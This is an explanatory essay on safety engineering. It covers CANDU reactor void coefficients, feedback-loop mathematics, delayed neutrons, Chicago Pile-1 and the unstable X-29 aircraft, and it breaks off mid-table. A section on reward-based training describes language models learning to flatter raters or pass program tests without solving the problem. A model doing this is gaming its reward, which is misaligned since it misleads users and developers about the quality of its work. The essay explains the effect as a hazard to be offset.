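# Offsetting Self-Reinforcing Hazards with Counteracting Mechanisms, in Safety Engineering and in AI

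## Self-reinforcing effects and the ways to offset them

A self-reinforcing effect is a change that causes more of the same change. A fire spreads because burning material heats whatever is next to it, and a bank run grows because each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors a reason to withdraw. Some machines contain such an effect because removing it would mean giving up something else the designers want. The designers instead add a mechanism that counteracts the effect, and safety then depends on that mechanism. Nuclear and aeronautical engineers have worked with such arrangements for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use arrangements that look similar, including penalties in training and AI systems that check other AI systems.

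The CANDU, a Canadian power reactor, is a well-documented case. Its fuel sits in tubes, and heavy water (water whose hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium) flows through them and carries away the heat. A separate tank of heavy water around the tubes, the moderator, slows the neutrons released when uranium atoms split, which makes them better at splitting other atoms. This design wastes so few neutrons that the reactor can run on unenriched uranium. The drawback is that if the coolant in the tubes boils or leaks away, the moderator keeps slowing neutrons, the chain reaction speeds up, and the extra heat boils more coolant. Engineers measure this effect by the void coefficient, the change in the chain reaction when steam bubbles replace liquid coolant, which is positive in a CANDU.

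The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission accepts the positive void coefficient of CANDU reactors on the condition that every plant has two independent, automatic emergency shutdown systems, which stop the reactor within two seconds (*Positive Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDUs*, 2015). In pressurised and boiling water reactors, by contrast, a loss of coolant lowers the power before any shutdown system acts.

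The commission allows the CANDU design to keep such an effect and rely on something that opposes it. How far this reasoning applies to other systems depends on how strong the opposing effect is and on what has to go right before it acts.

### The balance of two rates

In a feedback loop, the result of a process returns to the process as an input. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Feedback* defines feedback as positive if this input drives the process further in the direction it was already going, and negative if it drives the process back. The term "positive" does not imply that the effect is good.

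One line of mathematics captures the contest between the two. Let x be the distance of a system from its intended state, for instance the percentage by which a reactor's power exceeds its target. Then

dx/dt = (a − b)x,

where a is the rate at which the disturbance feeds itself and b the rate at which counteracting effects remove it. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^((a − b)t), with x₀ the initial disturbance. Everything turns on the sign of a − b, the net balance. Suppose that a is 0.5 per second and b is 0.6. The net balance is −0.1, and any disturbance halves about every seven seconds, although the self-reinforcing effect is present and large. If b is 0.4 instead, the net balance is +0.1, and an excess of 1 per cent passes 400 per cent within a minute.

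The margin is how far the rates can change before the sign flips. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.6, a rise of a fifth in a uses it up, and so does a fall of a sixth in b. The margin has to cover both real changes in the rates and errors in the engineers' estimates of them. Those errors can be large. Electricity Forum's *Reactor design puts safety into question* describes an internal document, obtained by the environmental group Greenpeace, in which staff of the Canadian regulator conceded that they had underestimated a measure of the CANDU effect by 50 per cent. An error of that size in a would be more than twice the margin in the example. Greenpeace called the effect the reactor's Achilles heel. Greg Rzentkowski, who directed the regulator's work on power reactors, replied that the shutdown systems exist to counteract this effect, and that they stop the chain reaction before it causes overheating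 even in a severe loss of coolant. The reply is adequate if those systems had enough reserve strength to cover the corrected figure, which their existence alone does not establish.

A real reactor has many rates to add up, usually expressed in terms of reactivity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary defines reactivity as ρ = 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of fissions in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1, the reaction sustains itself and ρ is zero; above that, ρ is positive and power rises. The lecture slides *CANDU Coolant-Void Reactivity* (2005) divide the effect of losing coolant into three contributions that add reactivity, including extra fissions by fast neutrons, and one that subtracts it. The total is positive but shrinks as the fuel ages. According to the slides, this breakdown holds only for standard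 CANDU dimensions and materials.

Coolant loss is one of several effects that change a reactor's reactivity. The power coefficient is the change in reactivity that follows a change in power, once the fuel, coolant and moderator have all responded. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004) explains that a reactor regulates itself only if its overall temperature coefficient is negative, and that the fuel contributes most to that coefficient. *CANDU Safety #3* (Snell, 2001) puts the power coefficient near zero for the CANDU and below zero for light-water reactors, which use ordinary water. A CANDU therefore regulates its own power only weakly. Snell considered a negative power coefficient convenient, because it simplifies the control system, but not necessary for the CANDU's safety. He considered a large positive coefficient unsafe, because any design would then need a very fast control system.

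He also did not think that more negative feedback is always better. Feedback that lowers power when a reactor heats up will raise power when it cools down, so a net balance always depends on the particular disturbance. In Snell's comparison, a broken steam line or an injection of cold water increases the power of a light-water reactor and reduces that of a CANDU, and a strongly negative coefficient requires more powerful shutdown systems to keep the reactor shut down afterwards.

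### Four kinds of compensator

A compensator is anything people rely on to counteract a self-reinforcing effect. Compensators differ most in what they need in order to work.

An inherent feature follows from the physics or make-up of the system, so it needs nothing else to work and nobody can switch it off. When uranium fuel heats up, its atoms vibrate more strongly and capture more of the passing neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction. According to Snell, this effect responds in milliseconds, faster than any machine could act. In SLOWPOKE, a 20-kilowatt research reactor, inherent feedback ends every disturbance without moving parts. No major power reactor works this way, which Snell attributes to economics and the power density such plants require. In the CANDU reactor, the prompt feedback is negative but small.

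A continuously acting controller needs power and sensors. In a chemical plant running a heat-releasing reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases heat faster. A controller reads a thermometer and opens the cooling valve a little more whenever the temperature rises. If the thermometer sticks or the pump loses electricity, the counteracting effect b drops while the self-reinforcing effect a stays the same. Flight computers make similar continuous corrections in aircraft that would otherwise tumble. CANDU reactors use compartments of ordinary water inside the core for this control, and the compartments absorb more neutrons as they fill.

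Such a controller takes a few seconds to respond, while each generation of the chain reaction lasts about a thousandth of a second. Control is possible because the reaction itself has a delay that the controller did not create. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge between tenths of a second and tens of seconds after the fission that produced them. As long as the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to sustain itself, power changes slowly enough for a machine to keep up. Once the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own, power changes too fast for any controller.

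Standby protection works only if it starts when needed. A fire sprinkler may sit idle for thirty years and then have to open within moments. A CANDU reactor has two shutdown systems of this kind. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core using springs and gravity, and the other injects a liquid containing gadolinium, a strong neutron absorber, into the moderator. In the model, b is close to zero until the system detects the danger and releases the rods, and then becomes very large. Normal operation gives operators no direct evidence of how well the protection would perform, so they have to test it.

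Gerry Frappier, an official at the Canadian regulator, offers a further reassurance in the video that accompanies the CNSC's explanation. He says that if the shutdown systems failed, damage to the core would disturb the precise geometry on which the effect depends, and the reaction would stop by itself. This would be an inherent feature, but one that acts only once the reactor has started to break. The video gives no analysis to support the claim.

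An operating rule works only if people follow it. Damp hay warms as microbes feed on it, the warmth speeds up the processes that release heat, and a large stack can catch fire on its own. Farmers therefore let hay dry before they stack it. This rule keeps a small without adding to b, and it fails if someone is in a hurry or misjudges how damp the hay is. Reactor operators follow similar limits on power and control rod position. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 began at low power, where that reactor's balance between self-reinforcing and offsetting effects was worst.

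Most large installations combine several of these methods. A CANDU reactor has weak inherent feedback, a controller for ordinary fluctuations, two standby systems for accidents, and rules about the conditions in which it may run.

### What compensation is not

People often confuse compensation with three other ways of making a dangerous system safer. One is removal, which eliminates the self-reinforcing effect, so a is zero and b has nothing to oppose. The terms used in nuclear engineering can mislead here. The IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) uses "inherent safety characteristic" only for the elimination of a hazard through the choice of materials and design: a plant without combustible materials is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens in it. The previous paragraphs used "inherent" in a weaker sense, for features that leave the hazard in place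 but oppose it through physics. The agency's consultants judged that eliminating every hazard was impossible in a power reactor of practical size. They also wanted definitions that would have kept anyone from calling Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe before the accidents. The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) still advises against using "inherently safe" for a whole plant.

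A barrier limits the damage without changing either rate. The IAEA's glossary defines it as a physical obstruction that prevents or inhibits the movement of people, radioactive substances or something else, such as fire. Redundancy means providing alternatives, identical or different, so that any one of them can do the job if another fails. It concerns the number of compensators, pumps or computers, not what they do. The CANDU's two shutdown systems, for example, are redundant compensators. The second system makes b more likely to arrive when the reactor needs it, but if both are too weak or too slow for the accident, a third system of the same design would not help much.

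A practical test separates these cases. Take the device away, and ask whether a disturbance that used to shrink now grows.

A containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, is a barrier that may save a city, but it isn't a compensating mechanism because it doesn't affect how power in the core rises or falls. The IAEA sorts passive safety equipment into four categories by how far it can work without outside signals, power and moving parts. Containment structures are in the highest category and gravity-driven rods that wait for a trip signal are in the lowest, so even a highly passive device may not be compensating. Nor is a passive device necessarily reliable, since it can still jam, corrode or break. The consultants of 1991 chose "no external inputs" as their criterion partly because some of them doubted the reliability of check valves, and they did not want the definition to depend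 on such judgements.

A living-room thermostat uses negative feedback, but in most homes it is not a compensator. A warm room loses heat faster than a cool one, so if the thermostat fails with the heating on, the room becomes uncomfortable but its temperature eventually levels off. The same thermostat would be a compensator if it controlled the chemical vessel's cooling system, because the vessel's temperature would keep climbing without it.

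Whether a relief valve counteracts a self-reinforcing effect depends on the system it is fitted to. On a tank filled by an air compressor, the valve only caps the pressure, since compressed air does not make more compressed air. On the chemical vessel, it can be standby protection, because the escaping vapour carries away heat that would have sped up the reaction. In a nuclear reactor, the valve's effect depends on the void coefficient, which describes how steam affects the reactor's power. Opening the valve lowers the pressure, which lets more water turn to steam. In a boiling water reactor, the additional steam reduces power, so the valve protects the pipes and also slows the chain reaction. In a reactor where steam raises power, the valve still protects the pipes but speeds up the chain reaction. Determining whether a component is a compensator therefore requires identifying the effect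 it is supposed to oppose and tracing the feedback loop, since the component's label is not enough.

### Reward-based training

Understanding the loop in an AI system requires some knowledge of how developers train it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, acquire their behaviour in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent tendency to follow instructions or be truthful.

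In reward-based training, which comes next, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The score may come from another network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Either way, the score is a proxy reward, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the developers want.

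The procedure contains a self-reinforcing effect. When a way of answering scores well, the model produces it more often in later rounds, where it is rewarded again, until it has crowded out the alternatives. Developers rely on this effect when the score matches their aims. When the two diverge, because raters like flattery or because a program can pass its tests without solving the problem, the same effect strengthens the flawed behaviour. In the model above, x is the frequency of that behaviour, a reflects how much the proxy reward favours it, and b must come from the countermeasures developers add. AI developers usually discover the balance between reinforcing and counteracting effects during or after training, whereas reactor physicists can calculate much of theirs from measured properties of the core before the reactor starts.

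## Why a favourable net balance is not enough

A system can be unsafe even when its counteracting effects outweigh the self-reinforcing one on paper, because that comparison relies on assumptions that may not hold. In the equation dx/dt = (a − b)x, every disturbance shrinks whenever b exceeds a, but the equation assumes that the compensator responds instantly and can push as hard as the disturbance requires. Engineers must also know a and b well enough to tell which is larger.

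### Compensators that act late

Most compensators lag behind the disturbance. In the chemical vessel, the thermometer has to warm up, the valve has to move and cold water has to travel through a pipe before the contents get any cooler. A second variable, y, can represent the disturbance as the compensator currently responds to it:

dx/dt = ax − by

dy/dt = (x − y)/τ

In the second equation, y moves towards x, and the lag τ sets how quickly. If x held still, y would close about 63 per cent of the gap in τ seconds. Once y has caught up, the first equation becomes dx/dt = (a − b)x again, so the net balance is the same as before.

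To find out when disturbances die away, suppose that x and y both change in proportion to e^(rt). Substituting this into the two equations gives

r² + (1/τ − a)r + (b − a)/τ = 0.

Disturbances die away if both solutions for r have negative real parts, which for this quadratic requires the middle and last coefficients to be positive. The last coefficient is positive when b > a, the condition for a favourable net balance. The middle coefficient is positive when aτ < 1, so the lag must be shorter than 1/a, the time the self-reinforcing effect would need to multiply a disturbance by e (about 2.7) if nothing opposed it.

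When a = 1 and b = 2 per second, the net balance is −1 per second regardless of the lag. With a lag of 0.5 seconds, the system overshoots a little and settles, with each swing less than a tenth the size of the one before. With a lag of 2 seconds, each swing is almost eleven times the size of the one before.

A stronger compensator does not fix this, because the condition aτ < 1 does not depend on b. If b rises from 2 to 4 while the lag stays at 2 seconds, the swings grow just as fast but come about every 5 seconds instead of every 9.5.

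Some compensators do nothing for a while before acting, which is worse than responding gradually from the start. Karl Johan Åström's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) gives a limit for this case. If a disturbance feeds itself at rate p and the response comes after a delay τ, any controller will amplify disturbances of some frequency by a factor of at least e^(pτ). (Even without a delay, Bode's integral implies that feedback which suppresses some disturbances amplifies others.) Åström's rule of thumb is to keep pτ below 0.33, which leaves room for error. For example, a short stick balanced upright falls faster than a long one, so a person with a neural lag of 0.07 seconds can only balance a stick of about half a metre or more, while a camera-guided machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of 4 centimetres.

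Late compensation has caused power oscillations in working reactors. In a boiling water reactor, steam lowers the power, so the void coefficient favours safety. But heat takes time to leave the fuel, and bubbles take time to rise through the core. If the reduction arrives when power is already falling, it deepens the fall, and the resulting shortage of steam makes the next rise larger. *Instability in BWR NPPs* recounts that designers thought they had solved this problem with uranium oxide fuel pellets, which release heat slowly and so weaken the feedback. Power densities then increased, fuel designs changed, and oscillations returned from the late 1970s.

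These reactors are more complicated than the two-variable model. With a single lag and no self-reinforcing effect (a = 0), the model is always stable, but with several lags in succession, a purely counteracting effect can cause a growing oscillation. Slowness can also help, as it does in the pellets, which smooth out quick changes in power before these reach the water.

On 9 March 1988, a technician at LaSalle 2, a boiling water reactor in Illinois, opened the wrong valve during a test, and the resulting false signal stopped both recirculation pumps. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988), water flow dropped while the control rods stayed where they were, and colder water entering the reactor then added reactivity. About five minutes later, the operators saw the power swinging between 25 and 50 per cent every two to three seconds. They tried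 twice to restart a pump and failed. As they prepared to shut the reactor down by hand, the automatic system did it at a power reading of 118 per cent, and the fuel stayed within its limits.

Engineers had analysed this kind of instability beforehand using the decay ratio, which is the size of one swing divided by the size of the previous one. Swings die out if the ratio is below 1. The licensing calculation for LaSalle gave 0.60, and the regulator accepted anything below 0.8 as evidence of stability. When General Electric, the reactor's designer, repeated the analysis with data from the event, the result was highly sensitive to modelling choices and input conditions. General Electric had recommended in 1984 that operators insert control rods immediately after a pump trip, but LaSalle's procedures omitted this step because the calculated margin looked so large. In a separate bulletin, the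 NRC (1988) asked all operators of boiling water reactors to make sure that their procedures, instruments and training would prevent uncontrolled oscillations.

### The limits of authority

A valve can only open fully, and a control rod can only go in as far as it will go. To include such a limit, write

dx/dt = px + u, with |u| ≤ U,

where p is the rate at which the disturbance feeds itself, u is the compensator's push, and U is its authority. When x is positive, the best response available is u = −U, and the disturbance then shrinks only if px is less than U. The system can therefore recover only from disturbances smaller than U/p. With p = 0.5 per second and U = 10 units per second, the boundary is at 20 units. Halving the authority moves it to 10, and so does doubling p. Beyond the boundary x grows whatever the controller does.

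Engineers cannot find this boundary by observing a system in ordinary operation. If the controller applies u = −2x until it reaches its limit U, a disturbance of 1 unit dies away at the same speed whether U is 5 or 5,000, and engineers who measure the net balance from small fluctuations will get −1.5 per second in both cases. They can determine U only from the equipment's known limits or by testing the system with a large disturbance.

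A compensator's routine work also uses up authority. If a steady outside influence raises x by 4 units per second, only 6 of the 10 units remain for anything else, and the boundary shrinks from 20 to 12. The water compartments that control a CANDU reactor's power have the same limit, because a compartment that is already nearly full can lower the power only slightly further.

A delay also reduces the recoverable range. If full authority becomes available only after T seconds, the disturbance grows by a factor of e^(pT) in that time, so the largest initial disturbance from which the system can recover is (U/p)e^(−pT). In the example, a delay of 2 seconds reduces it from 20 units to about 7. Whether a shutdown system is strong enough therefore depends on how long it takes to act. Real actuators are also limited in how fast they can move. In the disk drive that Åström analyses, the maximum current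 limits the arm's acceleration to 500 metres per second squared, and the maximum voltage limits its speed to 2.5 metres per second.

### Small differences between large effects

Even a fast compensator with ample authority is only as trustworthy as the estimate of the net balance. Suppose engineers estimate a self-reinforcing effect of 10 and a counteracting effect of 10.5, which gives a net balance of −0.5. Suppose also that the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 5 per cent, or 0.5 and 0.525. The standard deviation of the balance is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.7, which is larger than the 0.5 margin. There is therefore about a one in four chance that the true balance is positive.

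Now suppose the same −0.5 comes from 1 − 1.5. The errors are 0.05 and 0.075, so the uncertainty of the difference is about 0.09. The chance that the true balance is positive is less than one in a million.

The independence of errors in the two estimates matters. An error that inflates both effects by 5 per cent does little harm, because the balance only changes to −0.525. Underestimating the self-reinforcing effect by 5 per cent while overestimating the counteracting one by 5 per cent is much worse, because the true balance is then about +0.5 in the first system, though still about −0.4 in the second. Real changes have the same consequences as errors. If deposits gradually insulated a cooling pipe and reduced the counteracting effect by 5 per cent, the first system would become unstable, whereas the second could lose almost a third of that effect and remain stable.

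Large opposing effects also make the other two conditions harder to meet. By the rule aτ < 1, a self-reinforcing effect of 10 per second requires a lag below 0.1 seconds, whereas an effect of 1 per second allows a lag of almost 1 second. For a given authority, the stronger effect also leaves a recoverable range only a tenth as large. The same net balance is therefore more fragile when it results from large effects nearly cancelling than when the compensator dominates a small effect.

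Designers sometimes choose near-cancellation anyway. The ACR-1000, a planned successor to the CANDU, was to use ordinary water as its coolant. Losing this water raises reactivity because the water absorbs neutrons, but also lowers it because the water slows neutrons down. The designers made the net effect slightly negative by moving the fuel channels closer together and placing a neutron absorber in the centre of each fuel bundle.

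A total calculated as slightly negative might really be positive. *Application of GRS Methodology to Coolant Void Reactivity Uncertainty Analysis* (Colton, Connolly and Ovanes, 2008) describes a way to put an upper bound on it. A panel of experts listed what could affect the calculation and gave each input a range. The analysts then ran repeated simulations, varying all the inputs at once, at random. They needed at least 59 simulations, because if 95 per cent of possible results lie below some level, the chance that 59 random results all lie below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The largest of 59 results therefore exceeds that level with 95 per cent confidence, however many inputs are uncertain. The team ran 93 simulations, which allowed them to use the second-largest result as the bound and gave them more data on trends.

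Such a bound is only as reliable as the ranges behind it, and where the analysts had no validation data, they relied on expert judgement. The analysis also covered only a core in its normal long-term state, not the first load of fuel or the restart after a long shutdown, when the balance may differ.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Controlling a nuclear reactor depends on meeting the speed condition, which delayed neutrons make possible. When uranium-235 splits, 0.65 per cent of the neutrons released are delayed, and the rest are prompt neutrons, which come out almost instantly. The delayed neutrons come from fragments of the split nucleus that undergo radioactive decay for a while before releasing a neutron. The slowest important group has a half-life of about 55 seconds.

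This small fraction greatly slows the chain reaction's response. *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), a training text, gives a prompt neutron a lifetime of 0.001 seconds, but the average over all neutrons, including the wait for the delayed ones, is about 0.1 seconds. Engineers express the speed of a power rise as the reactor period T, which the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Period* (1993) defines as the time in which power changes by a factor of e. If the delayed neutrons are treated as a single group, the period after a small step in reactivity ρ satisfies

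ρ = ℓ/T + β/(1 + λT),

where ℓ is the prompt lifetime, β the delayed fraction and λ the rate at which the delayed neutrons' parent nuclei decay, about 0.08 per second. The following figures use β = 0.0065 and ignore the brief jump in power immediately after the step.

| Reactivity | Period if all neutrons were prompt | Actual period | Growth in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 1.7 s | 125 s | 0.8 per cent |
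| 0.003 | 0.33 s | 15 s | 7 per cent |
| 0.0065 | 0.15 s | 1.5 s | twofold |
| 0.013 | 0.08 s | 0.15 s | about 700-fold |

In the two-variable model, a is 1/T, where T is the reactor period, so a compensator's lag must be shorter than the period. At a reactivity of 0.0006, that gives a motor or a person two minutes to respond. If all neutrons were prompt, the limit would be 1.7 seconds.

When ρ equals β, the prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction, a state called prompt critical. Above that threshold, the delayed neutrons have little effect, and the period depends on the prompt lifetime. At twice β, a shutdown system that needs two seconds would act far too late. The equation gives a power increase of about 500,000-fold in that time, though the heating or destruction of the fuel would end the rise long before power reached that level. Many water-cooled reactors have prompt lifetimes nearer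 0.0001 seconds, so their power would grow about ten times faster above the threshold. Only effects inside the fuel, such as the extra neutron capture in hot uranium, act quickly enough. The training text therefore rules out any operation in which reactivity approaches β.

The threshold for prompt criticality also falls as uranium fuel is used, because plutonium-239 builds up in the fuel and has a delayed neutron fraction about a third as large as that of uranium-235. The same accidental increase in reactivity therefore brings an older core closer to prompt criticality than a fresh one.

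### Chicago Pile-1

Chicago Pile-1, the first artificial reactor, ran on 2 December 1942 under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. It was a stack of graphite blocks and uranium lumps, and Enrico Fermi's team controlled it with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. With all the cadmium out, its multiplication factor k was about 1.0006, which corresponds to the first row of the table. With prompt neutrons only, power would have risen by a factor of more than 10¹⁵ in a minute. With delayed neutrons included, the equation predicts a factor of about 1.6, and *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports about 2.

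In Fermi's report, two minutes is the approximate relaxation time, or period, of the pile with all its cadmium out, which means the intensity doubled in about 83 seconds. Popular accounts often give two minutes as the doubling time. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, which uses the experiment in an argument about AI, has the pile doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes. The confusion may go back to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, which defines the relaxation time as the time for the intensity to double. A doubling time of two minutes is still possible for the first run, because the reaction rose more slowly when a cadmium strip was partly inserted.

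Fermi credited the delayed neutrons with making the pile easy to run by hand. An operator pulled out the last strip, waited a few minutes for the intensity to reach the desired level, and pushed the strip back to about the critical position. After that, moving it a centimetre or two now and then was enough to offset small disturbances, mostly from changes in atmospheric pressure. One centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours.

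The pile also had more control capacity than it needed to stop the reaction. Any one of its several cadmium strips was enough, and magnets held two additional safety rods outside the pile. If the intensity passed a set limit, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in. According to Fermi, this device ended the first run at about half a watt, although *The Curve is Exponential* describes him ordering a colleague to insert a rod.

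With no cadmium left in it, Chicago Pile-1 had a k of 1.0006, so pulling a control rod out further could not have raised k. To reach prompt criticality, the team would have had to keep building, and they had stopped about one layer beyond the critical size. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* nevertheless credits the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics, and says that he chose not to pull the rod out further once k had reached 1.0006. By the figures in the table, the pile's power would have doubled about once a second at 0.65 per cent beyond criticality, the point at which the page says a reactor explodes. A person with a strip of cadmium would have been too slow to stop it, but the weighted rods might have been fast enough.

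Fermi's team also did not calculate the critical size accurately in advance. At a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the pile produced only 0.06% more neutrons than it lost, and Fermi later judged that the earlier experiments had underestimated the factor by 0.003 or 0.004. This error was at least five times the pile's final excess and about half the excess needed for prompt criticality. If the team had relied on those estimates and stacked the blocks to the planned height, it could have overshot badly. Instead, the team measured the neutron intensity as the pile grew and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical size. It fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 9.5 at the 54th, and the line through the points reached zero at about the 56th. Well before that layer, the team had inserted cadmium strips, which they removed only once a day, with precautions, to check how close the pile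 was to critical.

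## What it costs to stabilise an unstable aircraft

An operator could control Chicago Pile-1 by hand because its power took more than a minute to double. The X-29, an experimental jet that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1984 and 1992, was deliberately designed to be unstable. A slight upward tilt of its nose could double in about 0.12 seconds if nothing opposed it. No pilot can make corrections that quickly for long, so a computer made them.

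An aircraft's stability depends on where its lift acts relative to its centre of gravity, the point about which it pivots. The lift acts as if concentrated at one point, the centre of pressure. When the nose rises, the wings meet the air at a steeper angle and produce more lift. If the centre of pressure is behind the centre of gravity, the extra lift pushes the nose back down. If it is ahead, the aircraft is statically unstable, because the extra lift pushes the nose up further, which produces still more lift.

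Gunter Stein was a control engineer at Honeywell, which supplied the X-29's control hardware and software. His 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, later published with notes on subsequent events (Stein, 2003), explains the appeal of an unstable aircraft. In a stable aircraft, the lift acts behind the centre of gravity and tends to drop the nose, so the tail has to press down to balance it. The wings must then carry this downward push as well as the aircraft's weight, and the tail itself is heavy. Moving the lift forward reduces both penalties and makes the aircraft quicker to manoeuvre.

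The X-29's designers wanted only mild instability, and only near and above the speed of sound. But the centre of pressure moves sharply backwards as an aircraft goes supersonic, so an aircraft slightly unstable at supersonic speeds is far more unstable at lower ones. Some designers have less choice about instability. Takahashi (2025), in *Design Challenges Faced by Actively Stabilized High-Performance Aircraft*, points out that fast aircraft tend to be slender, with heavy components along the fuselage, and that limits on tail size can prevent them from having enough natural stability in yaw.

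To hold the X-29 steady, gyroscopes and accelerometers measured its motion, computers calculated a correction, and hydraulic actuators moved flaps on the wings, strakes at the tail and a pair of small wings near the nose. The pilot requested a motion with the stick, and the computers worked out which surfaces to move.

Stein made three claims about unstable systems. They are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount engineers can calculate. Their controllers are operationally critical, meaning that the system is safe only while the controller works. And their stability is only local, since even a good controller can recover only from disturbances below a certain size. He thought control engineers knew all this but did not always take it seriously, because their field had come to value mathematical rigour above physical consequences.

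### Bode's integral

The sensitivity function shows the added difficulty. Engineers treat a disturbance, such as gusty air, as a mixture of oscillations of different frequencies. At each frequency ω, the sensitivity |S| is the size of the resulting error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Where |S| is 0.1, feedback removes nine-tenths of the error, and where |S| is 2, feedback doubles it. The function is S = 1/(1 + L), where L describes how a signal changes in one pass through the controller and the aircraft. Frequencies are in radians per second, and one oscillation per second is about 6.3 radians per second.

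Hendrik Bode, an American engineer who worked on amplifiers, published a limit on this function for stable systems in 1945. The version that includes unstable systems is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(p),

where each p is an unstable pole, the rate at which a disturbance grows by itself. It is the same quantity as a in dx/dt = (a − b)x. (Re takes the real part, which matters only if the disturbance oscillates as it grows.) The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. In a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so the reduction and the amplification cancel exactly. In an unstable one there is always more amplification than reduction.

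Suppose a controller halves all disturbances between 0 and 10 radians per second. In a stable aircraft, it could balance this by doubling those between 10 and 20. If the aircraft has an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, the integral must be larger by 6π, or about 19, which is enough to double disturbances over a further 27 radians per second. Every controller that stabilises the aircraft has to add this amplification. The result assumes only that the controller and the aircraft both stop responding at very high frequencies. Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

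The same trade-off appears even in a stable system. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy calculated it for a controller that had to cancel friction in a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. Widening the range of frequencies the controller responded to by 50 per cent suppressed slow disturbances better, but it raised the peak of |S| from 1.92 to 3.29 and made disturbances just above the controlled range worse. They concluded that some satellites point most steadily with a slower controller than the usual safety rules would allow.

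The whole trade has to take place below what Stein called the "available bandwidth", the frequency up to which the loop behaves as its designers intended. The frequency axis has no end, so in theory a designer could spread the amplification over an enormous range, so thinly that it did no harm anywhere. But Stein pointed out that the loop would then have to respond in a precisely tuned way over that whole range. Real hardware doesn't, because metal flexes, computers sample at intervals, and air takes time to rearrange itself around a moving surface.

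### The X-29's missing ten degrees

Besides amplifying gusts, stabilising an unstable aircraft leaves less tolerance for error in the engineers' model of it. Engineers measure this tolerance by margins. The gain margin is how far the overall strength of the loop can change before the system becomes unstable. A statically unstable aircraft has two gain margins, because the system becomes unstable if the controller responds either too weakly or too strongly. The phase margin is how much additional lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, with 360 degrees for a full oscillation.

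The gain and phase margins can both be large even when a small change in strength and a small extra lag would together cause instability. The stability margin covers such combinations. It equals 1/Ms, where Ms is the peak of |S|, and it measures how close L comes to −1, the value at which 1 + L is zero and S becomes infinite. The peak also guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)), though the actual margin can be considerably larger. *Approximation of achievable robustness limit based on sensitivity inversion* (Cho and Lee, 2024) calls the peak a direct measure of robustness, because |S| also describes how much the controlled system changes when the aircraft differs from its model.

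US military specifications typically ask for a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two in either direction, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. To find out what the X-29 could achieve, Stein assumed the most economical shape he could for the sensitivity function. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the range over which the controller has to perform well, then stays flat at Ms up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. For this shape, Bode's integral reduces to Ωₐ ln Ms − Ω₁ = πp, and so

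Ms = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ].

The X-29's unstable pole was at 6 radians per second and Ω₁ was 3. Stein estimated the available bandwidth from the limits of the hardware. The sensors were good to about 120 radians per second, the airflow to 100 and the actuators to 70, but the fuselage's first bending mode and the computers' sampling each limited the bandwidth to about 40. The formula then gives a peak of about 1.7, which guarantees a phase margin of 34 degrees. A smoothed version that a real controller could follow reached 35 degrees.

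Demanding less of the controller would hardly have helped. Even with Ω₁ at zero, where feedback only keeps the aircraft from diverging and suppresses no disturbances, the peak is 1.6. A peak low enough to guarantee 45 degrees requires either twice the available bandwidth or an aircraft less than half as unstable, with a pole at about 2.5 radians per second. Stein's rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but the X-29's was less than seven times.

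Several design teams had worked on the aircraft using automated methods that hid this limit. According to Stein, they argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong, and none found a controller that met the specification. The X-29 flew because the authorities allowed it to fall short of the specification. Stein did his calculation after he knew the outcome, so its agreement with the margins measured in flight is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

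Pilots also had to accept poorer handling at first. *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* (Bosworth and Cox, 1989) reports that designers put stability and robustness ahead of handling because the aircraft was unstable and the early models were uncertain. Once flight tests had corrected the models, engineers adjusted the controls to improve handling. The two X-29s made 374 flights, and Stein records that the programme ended without incident.

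### Grauer's recalculation

Jared Grauer, a research engineer at NASA, went back to Stein's figures when the agency ran into a similar difficulty with the X-59, an aircraft intended to fly supersonically with a quieter sonic boom. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives no date of publication, but his references include websites he consulted in April 2024, so the paper is from that year at the earliest. He used detailed models of the X-29 that NASA had checked against flight data. Three of them cover its normal digital control system:

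| Flight condition | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak sensitivity | Phase margin | Extra delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
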